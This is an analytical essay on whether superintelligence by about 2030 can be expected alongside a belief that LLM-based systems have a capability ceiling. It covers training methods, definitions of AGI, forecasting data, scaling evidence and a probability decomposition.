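# Near-term superintelligence and a ceiling on large language models: can both be held at once?

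## The two claims and the terms they use

The first claim is that superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people and large organisations at nearly all intellectual work, will arrive within a few years. The second is that AI built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will never get that far. A few people hold both claims, which seem to conflict because LLMs are behind most of AI's recent progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to holding both in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is unclear whether LLMs can reach superintelligence, and that other approaches may do so soon even if LLMs do not.

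Which combination is true matters in practice. If LLMs themselves become superintelligent by 2030, today's models are early versions of the systems to prepare for, and much of what researchers learn by testing them should carry over. If something else becomes superintelligent by then, progress in LLMs might give little warning, and safety methods that rely on particular features of LLMs, such as reading a model's written reasoning, might not apply. If LLMs stall and nothing replaces them for decades, people will mostly have to cope with cheaper and more widespread versions of today's models. The remaining case, in which LLMs become superintelligent but slowly, is probably the easiest for researchers, who would have both time and a familiar object of study.

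### From text predictor to working system

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average penalty. To generate text with the same network, a program picks a token using the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, as *Automating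 Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In one version, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A more recent version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose results a program can check easily and reliably, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code with tests.

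One popular method of this kind, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the text in the two successes and lowers the probability of the text in the six failures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of GRPO's success to its focus on tasks whose answers can be checked.

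All of these stages change the weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. "Text predictor" describes how an LLM starts out, but it is a poor description of what developers do to it afterwards.

After training, the developers release the model with its weights fixed. Most of what a 2026 system does after that works by changing the model's context, the text it takes as input.

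Reasoning text is the simplest case. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. The weights don't change, however long the reasoning is. The model learns to reason this way during reinforcement learning. According to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), it learns to put its reasoning between a pair of markers so that the software can remove it or display it separately. Some models also have a setting for how much reasoning to do.

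Tools work through text too. The model writes a structured request, say for a web search or a run of a Python program, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. Developers can describe the available tools in the prompt without changing the weights. They can also train the model to use tools, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights before release. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three approaches.

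A memory file is a document that the system writes in one session and loads into the context in a later one. To run a team of agents, the software starts many copies of a model, gives each its own instructions and passes messages among them. Genewein and colleagues say specialisation in today's teams is often superficial, because the members may be one generalist model with different prompts. They attribute much of the efficiency gain to working in parallel. Neither memory files nor teams change the model's weights.

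A system can therefore store new information for months while the weights of its central network stay the same. What happens during use affects the weights only if developers do more training. They often do, because a model's best outputs, including its reasoning, are useful for training its successor. An LLM-based system is any AI whose abilities come mainly from an LLM. The term includes the further training, reasoning text, tools, memory files and teams of copies.

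### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this and several rival definitions for taking human abilities as the measure of generality. Genewein and colleagues require an AI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt psychologists' tests of people to score each AI from 0% to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Hendrycks definition does not settle whether an AI must act on its own or only perform well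 on request.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by years. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two questions on the subject. One asks when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. That system has to pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), do well on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The other question asks about "general" AI, and its criteria, as copied on Longterm Wiki, include a tougher two-hour Turing test and a robotics task. In 2026 the median forecasts on one page were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, with between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each question. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics could give both answers without having a view on the limits of language models.

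Metaculus forecasters also estimated how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, and their median answer was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stricter "general AI". Adding medians is crude, and the 357 people who answered may expect faster progress than other forecasters. Still, these dates should not be read as a sequence within a single forecast.

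Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant it to be more inclusive than AGI or superintelligence, so a system with large gaps in its abilities would qualify if it changed the world enough. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

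A survey from the spring of 2026 gives some idea of how much the two terms differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. The survey also set a demanding definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% chance of an agriculture-sized impact by 2040. The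 arithmetic is rough, but these experts evidently think AI could have an impact that large without first meeting this definition of AGI.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence, which they call ASI, to exceed large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. AlphaGo does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably outperform them, and in about a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit rules out technology good enough for the experts to build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem. A single ASI may also consist of millions of copies acting together, so a large team of LLM agents could qualify in principle.

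Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, that treats intelligence as a matter of degree:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that AGI and superintelligence are regions on one continuum, and that the exact position of the boundaries matters less than the large distance between them. They do not use it to test anything, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

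That distance matters when someone puts a date on the first claim. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is far above the median human but short of beating whole research fields. The dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are for a still earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in August, the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier. The group also made explicit that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove them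 wrong.

The group's general position is more cautious than its dates might suggest. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), it says that AGI and superintelligence "might be built soon", but that it cannot confidently name a year. Doubt about LLMs makes it hard to defend the claim that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2030, but not the claim that it might.

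### Four routes upward, and what counts as a new paradigm

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The first is scaling, in which developers keep making models larger and adding computing power and data. The second is a paradigm shift, in which researchers find a substantially different way to build AI. The third is a collective, in which many AGI agents together achieve what none could alone, much as a research institute can outdo any one of its scientists. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and the better systems that result do the next round of research faster.

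The four routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another. Only scaling has a track record to extrapolate from, which helps explain why so many forecasts rely on it. All four start from AGI, which the DeepMind researchers do not think AI has reached. The dispute about language models concerns an earlier stage, since some people place the ceiling below AGI.

Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. In that recipe, a model goes through pretraining and further training, its weights are then fixed, and it uses reasoning, retrieval and tools at run time. The claim of consensus is their observation about their field, not a survey result. The missing ingredients they list include far longer contexts, working memory, reliable decision-making in interactive settings, and continual learning, which is the ability to acquire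 new concepts and skills during use and retain them.

They regard most work on these gaps as evolution of the current recipe, because a very large research community is already pursuing it with frontier-scale models. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes to completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, perhaps with hardware that imitates the spiking of biological neurons, or with reinforcement learning instead of text prediction as the first stage of training. They think such shifts are close to impossible to predict, and most likely to come once evolution of the current recipe has stopped producing improvements.

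The boundary between the two categories is blurry. Their discussion of evolutions includes Mamba, an architecture that replaces the attention mechanism central to current LLMs. World models, which are internal simulations of how an environment behaves, appear in both categories. An idea's category seems to depend partly on how many people already work on it, which can change within a year.

To judge whether LLMs can reach superintelligence, it is more useful to ask where a system's abilities come from. In this stricter sense, a new paradigm is a way of building AI systems whose abilities do not come mainly from an LLM. A Mamba network that learns by predicting text is still a language model, even if its architecture is unusual. An LLM that also updates its weights as it works would still be an LLM-based system, provided most of its abilities still come from the LLM. A person can therefore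 accept that today's recipe falls short of AGI and still expect systems developed from it to reach superintelligence. Anyone who says that language models will *never* reach it has to rule out those later systems as well.

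## What it means to say that language models have a ceiling

People who doubt LLMs say that these models will plateau, hit a wall or run into a ceiling, often as if these were the same thing. The Obsolete Newsletter credits Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, with the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and mentions that he argued in April 2024 that LLMs were hitting diminishing returns. Those are different claims, since progress can continue under diminishing returns, though each gain takes more resources. People use these terms for at least five different claims, and someone could accept two or three of them and still expect LLMs to become superintelligent.

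### Five claims

The simplest claim is that some measure of ability has stopped rising. The claim has to specify an input, because ability can level off as one input grows while still rising with another. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, define a plateau for one input, the length of an agent's run. They gave agents built on 2025 models increasingly large context budgets and prompted any agent that tried to stop early to keep working. For each task, they measured the change in success rate from one budget to the next. They then averaged these changes and put a lower confidence bound on the average, so that a few lucky runs would not count as progress. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, partly because, as the context filled up, agents lost correct answers they had reached earlier. This plateau limits only what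 those models gain from longer runs, and a better model could start higher and level off later.

A second claim is that ability keeps rising but each gain takes more compute than the last. Suppose a test score rises five points whenever developers multiply training compute by ten. A gain of twenty points then takes ten thousand times the compute, and a gain of twenty-five takes a hundred thousand times. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows a straight line and never flattens, but at some point nobody will pay for the next step. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, worries about this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). His example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark.

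Others say that an input will run out, whether text, chips or money. Money may be the easiest to overlook. Carlini compares LLMs with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, then halved within about five years and never recovered, even though rockets had not reached a physical limit. He estimates that the most expensive LLM training run of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and that the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions. Growth like this depends on investors continuing to believe in it.

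Text is more complicated, because developers can partly replace human writing with models' own output. To make its reasoning model r1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model attempt hard problems and trained it on the attempts that worked. A shortage of human writing therefore limits pretraining more than practice at maths or programming, where a program can mark the answers. The shortage could still matter a great deal in subjects where an expert needs a week to check an answer.

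Many serious critics of LLMs have the fourth claim in mind, and "plateau" is a bad name for it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects powerful AI to work more like the human brain, called himself an "LLM plateau-ist" in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). In a correction added in June 2026, he said he still basically stood by the post but regretted the word. He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, yet they are not going to take over the world. Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess engine would be stuck at 50% however good its chess became.

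According to the correction, he should have said that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others matter so much that LLMs will never become transformative AI. This is a claim of permanent weakness, and it changes what counts as evidence. A stronger Stockfish is no evidence about whether Stockfish will learn sports trivia, and another record in mathematics might be just as little evidence about whatever LLMs are supposed to lack. Saying that LLMs will never become transformative AI is also bolder than denying that they will become superintelligent, since transformative AI is a lower bar.

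Last, someone might have a proof that LLMs cannot do something. Carlini compares LLMs with attempts to reach the moon by building taller towers or flying hot air balloons. Physical laws explain why those fail, and he knows of no such law for LLMs. A proof would need a precise description of the system and of the task, and the result depends on what counts as the system. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, so some problems need more steps than it can perform in a single run. But a model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, so the number of steps grows with the text, and the limit on a single run no longer limits the system that people use.

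A proof can also be too general to support both claims. For example, no computer program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That limit applies equally to a superintelligence built without LLMs, so it gives no reason to expect such a system to do better. To support both claims, a proof would have to cover everything an LLM-based system can do and not apply to at least one alternative.

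### What the trends rule out

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived talk of a plateau. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt found mixed evidence for one. He had thought a very large jump in 2025 quite plausible, but it had not come, and pretraining seemed to be giving weaker returns. But progress had been somewhat faster than usual on a set of mostly software tasks from the evaluation group METR. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, although a single bump early in the year could explain the difference.

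Greenblatt took this as evidence for several more years of fairly fast progress, and against the idea that AI had reached the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4. One disappointing year still made him less confident about very early dates. His probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%, while his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

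Scores have since risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported a record score of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record by 13 points to 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. Two releases don't establish a new pace, and a year of little progress could follow, but the scores show that LLMs had not stopped improving by late 2026.

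Many users could understandably think that language models have reached a ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. The difference shows up on hard, complex or long tasks. Someone who mainly uses a model to tidy up emails may not notice any further improvement.

Scores on individual benchmarks also level off because no model can score above 100%. If models climb from 30% to 95% on a hard mathematics test within a year, the curve has to level off soon, even if the models keep improving at mathematics.

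The trends arguably support the critics' point that each gain takes more computing than the last. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Progress in those years therefore came with rapidly growing capacity, as one would expect if the critics were right about this. The comparison between progress and capacity is loose, because index points have no natural size and many of the chips serve customers instead of training models. Still, each step has probably taken more computing than the one before, even during a period of very fast progress, so diminishing returns alone don't imply a ceiling.

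If quarterly additions of compute keep growing 2.5 times a year, they will increase tenfold in about two and a half years and reach roughly 39 times their present level in four. That would allow one more tenfold step and most of another before the end of 2030, or more if developers devote a larger share of chips to training. But Greenblatt expected the growth of compute to start slowing around 2029. The data rule out a chip shortage that has already stopped progress, but not one that arrives around the dates given in the near-term forecasts. They also don't show whether investors will keep paying.

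A study from February 2026 did find limits that stay put, at least on some tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of models, most of them with openly available weights, on six benchmarks. They asked how well the best models do for a given amount of pretraining compute. The very top score can be a fluke, so they estimated the level that 98% of models fall below, using this curve:

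q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 1, a perfect score.

They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge and graduate-level science, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer training methods had not raised the best attainable score on these tests for a given amount of compute. On hard competition mathematics, that score kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the best attainable score on the mathematics test rose from 3% to 94% between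 the earliest and latest models in the data. It rose only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training can do a great deal for mathematics but much less for the store of facts in a small network, a weakness that developers can reduce by building a larger model. The fixed lines are limits only for a given amount of compute, and on MMLU-Pro larger models keep a clear advantage over small ones. The formula always levels off, so a good fit can't show that ability would level off on a test with no maximum score. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new kind of training or architecture could raise the line.

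None of this tests for a permanent weakness. An index that combines benchmarks can keep rising as long as models improve at enough of what it covers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Byrnes could fairly cite that result, but so could someone who expects next year's models to pass, because one round of tests can't distinguish a lasting weakness from one that developers haven't fixed yet.

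In his 2023 post, Byrnes divided people who expect LLMs to plateau into two groups. The first group has theoretical reasons and thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of machine. The second had empirical reasons, being unimpressed by the models of the time and expecting data or compute to run out first. Progress since then should weaken the second group's case much more than the first's.

### How much the word "LLM" covers

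A claim about what LLMs will never do also depends on what counts as an LLM. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter separated three positions that are easy to confuse. The first is that the present setup, made bigger, will never reach AGI. The second is that no transformer (the network design behind most current LLMs) trained to predict language will, although a transformer with a different objective might. The third is that no language model built on a transformer will, although one with another architecture or training process might. The third position is much broader than the first, so it needs much more argument.

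The term "language model" can cover more or less of the surrounding system. In its narrowest sense it means the bare pretrained network. It is easy to believe that this network has a ceiling, but that matters little in practice, because developers almost always train it further before anyone uses it. Further training can also raise performance a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that bare models already came close to the best attainable scores on knowledge tests but fell well short of them on mathematics and on following instructions. An estimate of LLMs' limits based on bare models would therefore have been about right for knowledge but much too low for the other two.

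More broadly, "LLM" can mean a whole system built on a language model, including further training and tools, and the dispute is worth having about LLMs in this sense. Byrnes seems to agree at least about including the training, since by 2026 he took it for granted that "LLM" covers heavy reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

At its broadest, the term "language model" could cover any system that contains an LLM. A robot might plan and learn with an entirely new algorithm and use a small language model to talk to its owner. If that robot became superintelligent, it would be odd to credit the language model. Yet anyone who says that no system containing an LLM will ever be superintelligent has to rule out this robot too, and I can't think of a reason to.

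In 2023, Byrnes sorted the possible routes to transformative AI into five categories. A and B are LLMs, C is a broader class around them, and D and E lie outside that class. E covers systems that don't use deep neural networks. Byrnes defines a plateau-ist as someone who thinks A and B, and usually C as well, will fall short of transformative AI. He gave all three a low probability of reaching it, but he was nervous about dismissing C because it includes many designs that have never occurred to him. Anyone who defines "LLM" broadly and claims that LLMs will literally never reach transformative AI has the same problem.

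### Hard cases, and the trouble with relabelling

Reasoning models are an obvious test of these definitions. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with "introducing a new paradigm of thinking prior to answering". That is fair in ordinary speech, but by the definition used here they are LLM-based systems, because reinforcement learning had to start from what pretraining had produced. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt at a problem with the group's average, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. A network that had never learned from text would fail nearly every time and have almost no successes to learn from.

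A model whose weights change every night is harder to classify. Suppose developers train an LLM each evening on what it did that day. In the first month it is plainly an LLM-based system. After ten years, most of its abilities might come from its own experience, and it might then count as a new paradigm, although nobody could say which night it became one. Byrnes doubts that developers can get this far. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that LLM training after pretraining can't be modified into "real" continual learning. Because he said this in advance, he would have been wrong about LLMs if nightly training did achieve it, and he couldn't defend his claim by replying that the system was no longer an LLM.

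If a team of LLM agents invents a learning algorithm that doesn't rely on text prediction, and the resulting AI becomes superintelligent, its abilities come from the new algorithm. The ceiling on LLMs still holds, even though LLMs invented the algorithm. But if the new network learns mainly by imitating an LLM's output, its abilities come mainly from that LLM, regardless of its architecture or who wrote its code.

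Critics need to settle these cases before the results come in. Suppose a critic says that no LLM will ever do a certain task, a system does it, and the critic replies that the system used reinforcement learning and so wasn't really an LLM. That reply is fair only if the critic excluded reinforcement learning from the start. Otherwise, no result could have counted against the claim. Carlini describes a related habit, in which people name something LLMs supposedly can't do, see an LLM do it, and then say the real limit is somewhere else. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific capability that would change their mind.

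He also offers some candidates: that LLMs can't learn from a handful of examples, can't do better than the material they learned from, can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps, and can't produce new knowledge. By his own account, the first three were already partly wrong in March 2025. For instance, language models trained on the chess games of weak players had learned to play better than any of those players. He thought only the last might hold, though he found it hard to state precisely. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A critic who dismissed this as applying old ideas to a new problem would have to dismiss most human discoveries for the same reason.

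Believers in LLMs can also define the term so broadly that "LLMs will get there" can't fail, by counting every successor as an LLM because it shares an ancestor with ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the history of AI as a family tree, with branches at modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and written reasoning (2024). It then asks how much of a new paradigm we would need. That's a better question than whether we need one, because a change as small as written reasoning might leave us with an LLM-based system, while a change as large as modern deep learning probably would not.

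### How high is the ceiling?

Someone can believe in a ceiling without knowing where it is. Carlini expected something fundamental to prevent LLMs from growing exponentially in ability, but admitted that he didn't know what. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, LLMs could outdo human experts at most or even all economically useful intellectual tasks. These views are consistent because the limit might be very high.

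If the ceiling lies above superintelligence, the two claims don't conflict. Every physical machine has some limit, so in that sense LLMs surely have one. But LLMs could become superintelligent before reaching it, which means that the second claim, that they will never get that far, is false. Someone who believes only in this sort of ceiling can expect superintelligence without a new paradigm.

The ceiling could also lie below superintelligence but above the automation threshold, the level of ability at which AI can carry out AI research without people. LLM-based systems would then never become superintelligent, but they could search for a kind of AI that would. A commenter on Byrnes's post held a similar view in 2023. He thought LLMs would plateau, but only after becoming good enough to help people create an improved kind of LLM, and that the process would then repeat. He imagined automated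 systems trying millions of ideas drawn from published papers and code. If the search succeeds quickly, superintelligence could arrive soon even though LLMs have a ceiling.

If the ceiling is below the automation threshold, people have to find the new paradigm themselves, though LLMs can still help. In the same discussion, Byrnes grouped LLM coding and research assistants with programming libraries and question-and-answer websites, which save researchers time without doing the research for them. Superintelligence by 2030 would then depend on human researchers finding the new paradigm in the next few years, with somewhat better tools than they have now.

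"Height" is a simplification, because a system can be very good at one thing and very bad at another. The effect of a permanent weakness depends on whether AI research needs the missing ability. If LLMs always negotiated poorly with strangers, they would fall short of superintelligence but might still automate AI research completely. If they could never form a genuinely new concept, they might write all the code for an experiment but never think of the experiment worth running. Greenblatt treats automating research engineering and automating all AI research as separate milestones, perhaps three months to a year and a half apart. A ceiling could fall between them, leaving people to supply the ideas while LLMs do nearly everything else.

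The ceiling doesn't have to be absolute, either. In a footnote, Byrnes offers a weaker version of his view, in which LLMs slow down so much that another approach reaches transformative AI first. Someone who holds this version doesn't have to show that LLMs would never reach it.

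## When the two claims are consistent, and what holding both commits a person to

Both claims can be true if something other than an LLM becomes superintelligent by the end of 2030. Suppose a small team publishes a new learning algorithm in 2028, a company scales it up in 2029, and by late 2030 the resulting system outperforms whole research institutes, while the best LLMs still can't run a business unaided. Superintelligence would then have arrived within a few years, even though LLMs might never reach it.

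Two claims can be consistent even if they are unlikely to both be true, just as a coin can land heads ten times in a row. People who hold both claims usually mean that each one is likely, so the probabilities they assign must also be consistent. They also need reasons for both claims. Much of the evidence for an early date comes from the progress of LLMs, and someone who thinks LLMs will fall short may not be entitled to rely on it.

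### Adding up the probabilities

Superintelligence can arrive by a given date in two ways. Either an LLM-based system gets there by then, or no LLM-based system does and something else does. These can't both happen, so their probabilities add:

P(S) = P(L) + (1 − P(L)) · P(N | not L)

P(S) is the chance of superintelligence by the date, and P(L) is the chance that an LLM-based system reaches it by then. P(N | not L) is the chance that a new paradigm reaches it by then, assuming that LLM-based systems don't. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever a person believes about AI. Hybrid systems have to be counted as either LLM-based or a new paradigm, and that choice is the only part open to argument.

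To find out what someone must believe about new paradigms, solve for the last term:

P(N | not L) = (P(S) − P(L)) / (1 − P(L))

A person might give superintelligence a 70% chance by the end of 2030 but give LLM-based systems only a 10% chance of reaching it by then. This person has to believe that, if LLM-based systems fall short, a new paradigm has about a 67% chance of reaching it instead ((0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9). From December 2026, that leaves four years for somebody to find a different way of building AI, make it work and develop it into superintelligence.

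Someone who gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, with the same 10% for LLMs, needs to give a new paradigm a chance of only (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 11%. The table shows this required chance for several combinations of the other two numbers.

| Superintelligence by 2030 | If LLMs get 0% | If LLMs get 10% | If LLMs get 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | impossible |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 29% |
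| 70% | 70% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 86% |

One entry is impossible because superintelligence can't be less likely than one of the ways of getting it.

The difference between 67% and 11% is easier to judge as a yearly rate. If the chance is the same every year, 67% over four years is about 24% a year, and 11% is about 3%. Many people could accept 3% a year just because surprises happen. But 24% a year is a forecast about research, and whoever makes it ought to be able to name the research or explain why it doesn't matter which project succeeds. For comparison, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who think AGI needs another big paradigm shift should still allow a 25% chance of it within three to five years. Using his figure for superintelligence, which is generous, and adding 10% for LLMs gives an overall chance of about a third.

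The 10% for LLMs is an upper limit, because the ceiling claim is that LLMs will never become superintelligent, while P(L) covers only the period up to 2030. Someone who is 90% sure of the ceiling should probably put P(L) below 10%, since some of that 10% belongs to futures in which LLMs become superintelligent later, such as in 2035 or 2050. If P(L) is 4%, the new paradigm needs a probability of 69%.

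The lowest probability a person can consistently give to both claims being true is the sum of their probabilities for each claim, minus 100%. Someone who gives 70% to superintelligence by the end of 2030 and 90% to the ceiling must give at least 60% to both. They have to think it more likely than not that LLMs will never become superintelligent but some other kind of AI will by the end of 2030. Anyone who accepts each claim separately but rejects this conclusion has given at least one of the claims too high a probability.

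With 20% and 90%, the minimum is 10%. With 20% and 75%, the sum is below 100% and there is no minimum, because the whole 20% could come from LLMs. A person with those numbers leans towards a ceiling and thinks superintelligence by 2030 can't be ruled out, but doesn't need a view about new paradigms. A probable ceiling is therefore easy to combine with "it can't be ruled out" but hard to combine with "I'm confident".

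The hard combination is easier to hold if the person believes the ceiling is fairly high, because the 67% already includes new paradigms that LLM agents invent. Suppose, for illustration, that a new paradigm has a 90% chance of producing superintelligence by 2030 if LLMs learn to carry out AI research without people soon enough, and a 20% chance if they don't. To reach 67%, the person must then think LLMs have a two-in-three chance of learning this in time, since 2/3 × 90% plus 1/3 × 20% is about 67%. With numbers like these, confidence in both claims requires confidence that LLMs will become extremely good at research and still fall short of superintelligence.

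The chance of a new paradigm is also conditional on LLMs falling short, which could raise or lower it. If LLMs visibly stall, researchers and investors may move to the alternatives, or they may leave the field. Carlini's comparison with the space programme illustrates how a boom can end while the technology still works. And if LLMs fall short because intelligence is harder to build than people thought, other approaches are less likely to succeed too. Anyone who estimates the chance of a new paradigm assuming today's budgets, and then puts it into the equation unchanged, may be using too high a figure.

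### Do the reasons for an early date survive?

Suppose a traveller expects to reach a mountain village by six because of the railway timetable, then learns that the line ends halfway. She might still get there by six if somebody gives her a lift, but the timetable is no longer a reason to expect it. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for a conclusion without being evidence that the conclusion is false.

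Believing in a ceiling on LLMs can do the same to a short forecast:

1. Most forecasts of superintelligence by about 2030 rely mainly on trends in LLM-based systems.
2. Those trends are a reason to expect superintelligence by then only if LLM-based systems will become superintelligent or will build something else that does.
3. The person thinks LLM-based systems will do neither in time.
4. So the trends, and the forecasts that rely on them, give this person no reason to expect superintelligence by 2030.
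5. If the person is still confident about 2030, the confidence needs other grounds.

There is good evidence that short-timeline forecasts rely on LLM trends. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has many of these trends among its sources, including METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the growth of AI computing capacity and the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Opinion has also shifted along with the models. An update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, then a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. No other approach had replaced LLMs in between, so LLMs presumably account for most of the change.

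In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance also share the assumption, seeing LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them will agree, when asked directly, that AI might change in important ways first, but then answer every other question as if it won't. If that figure is even roughly right, someone who believes in a ceiling on LLMs can't treat the field's short timelines as expert support, because most of those experts would be predicting that LLMs will lead to superintelligence, which this person thinks will never happen.

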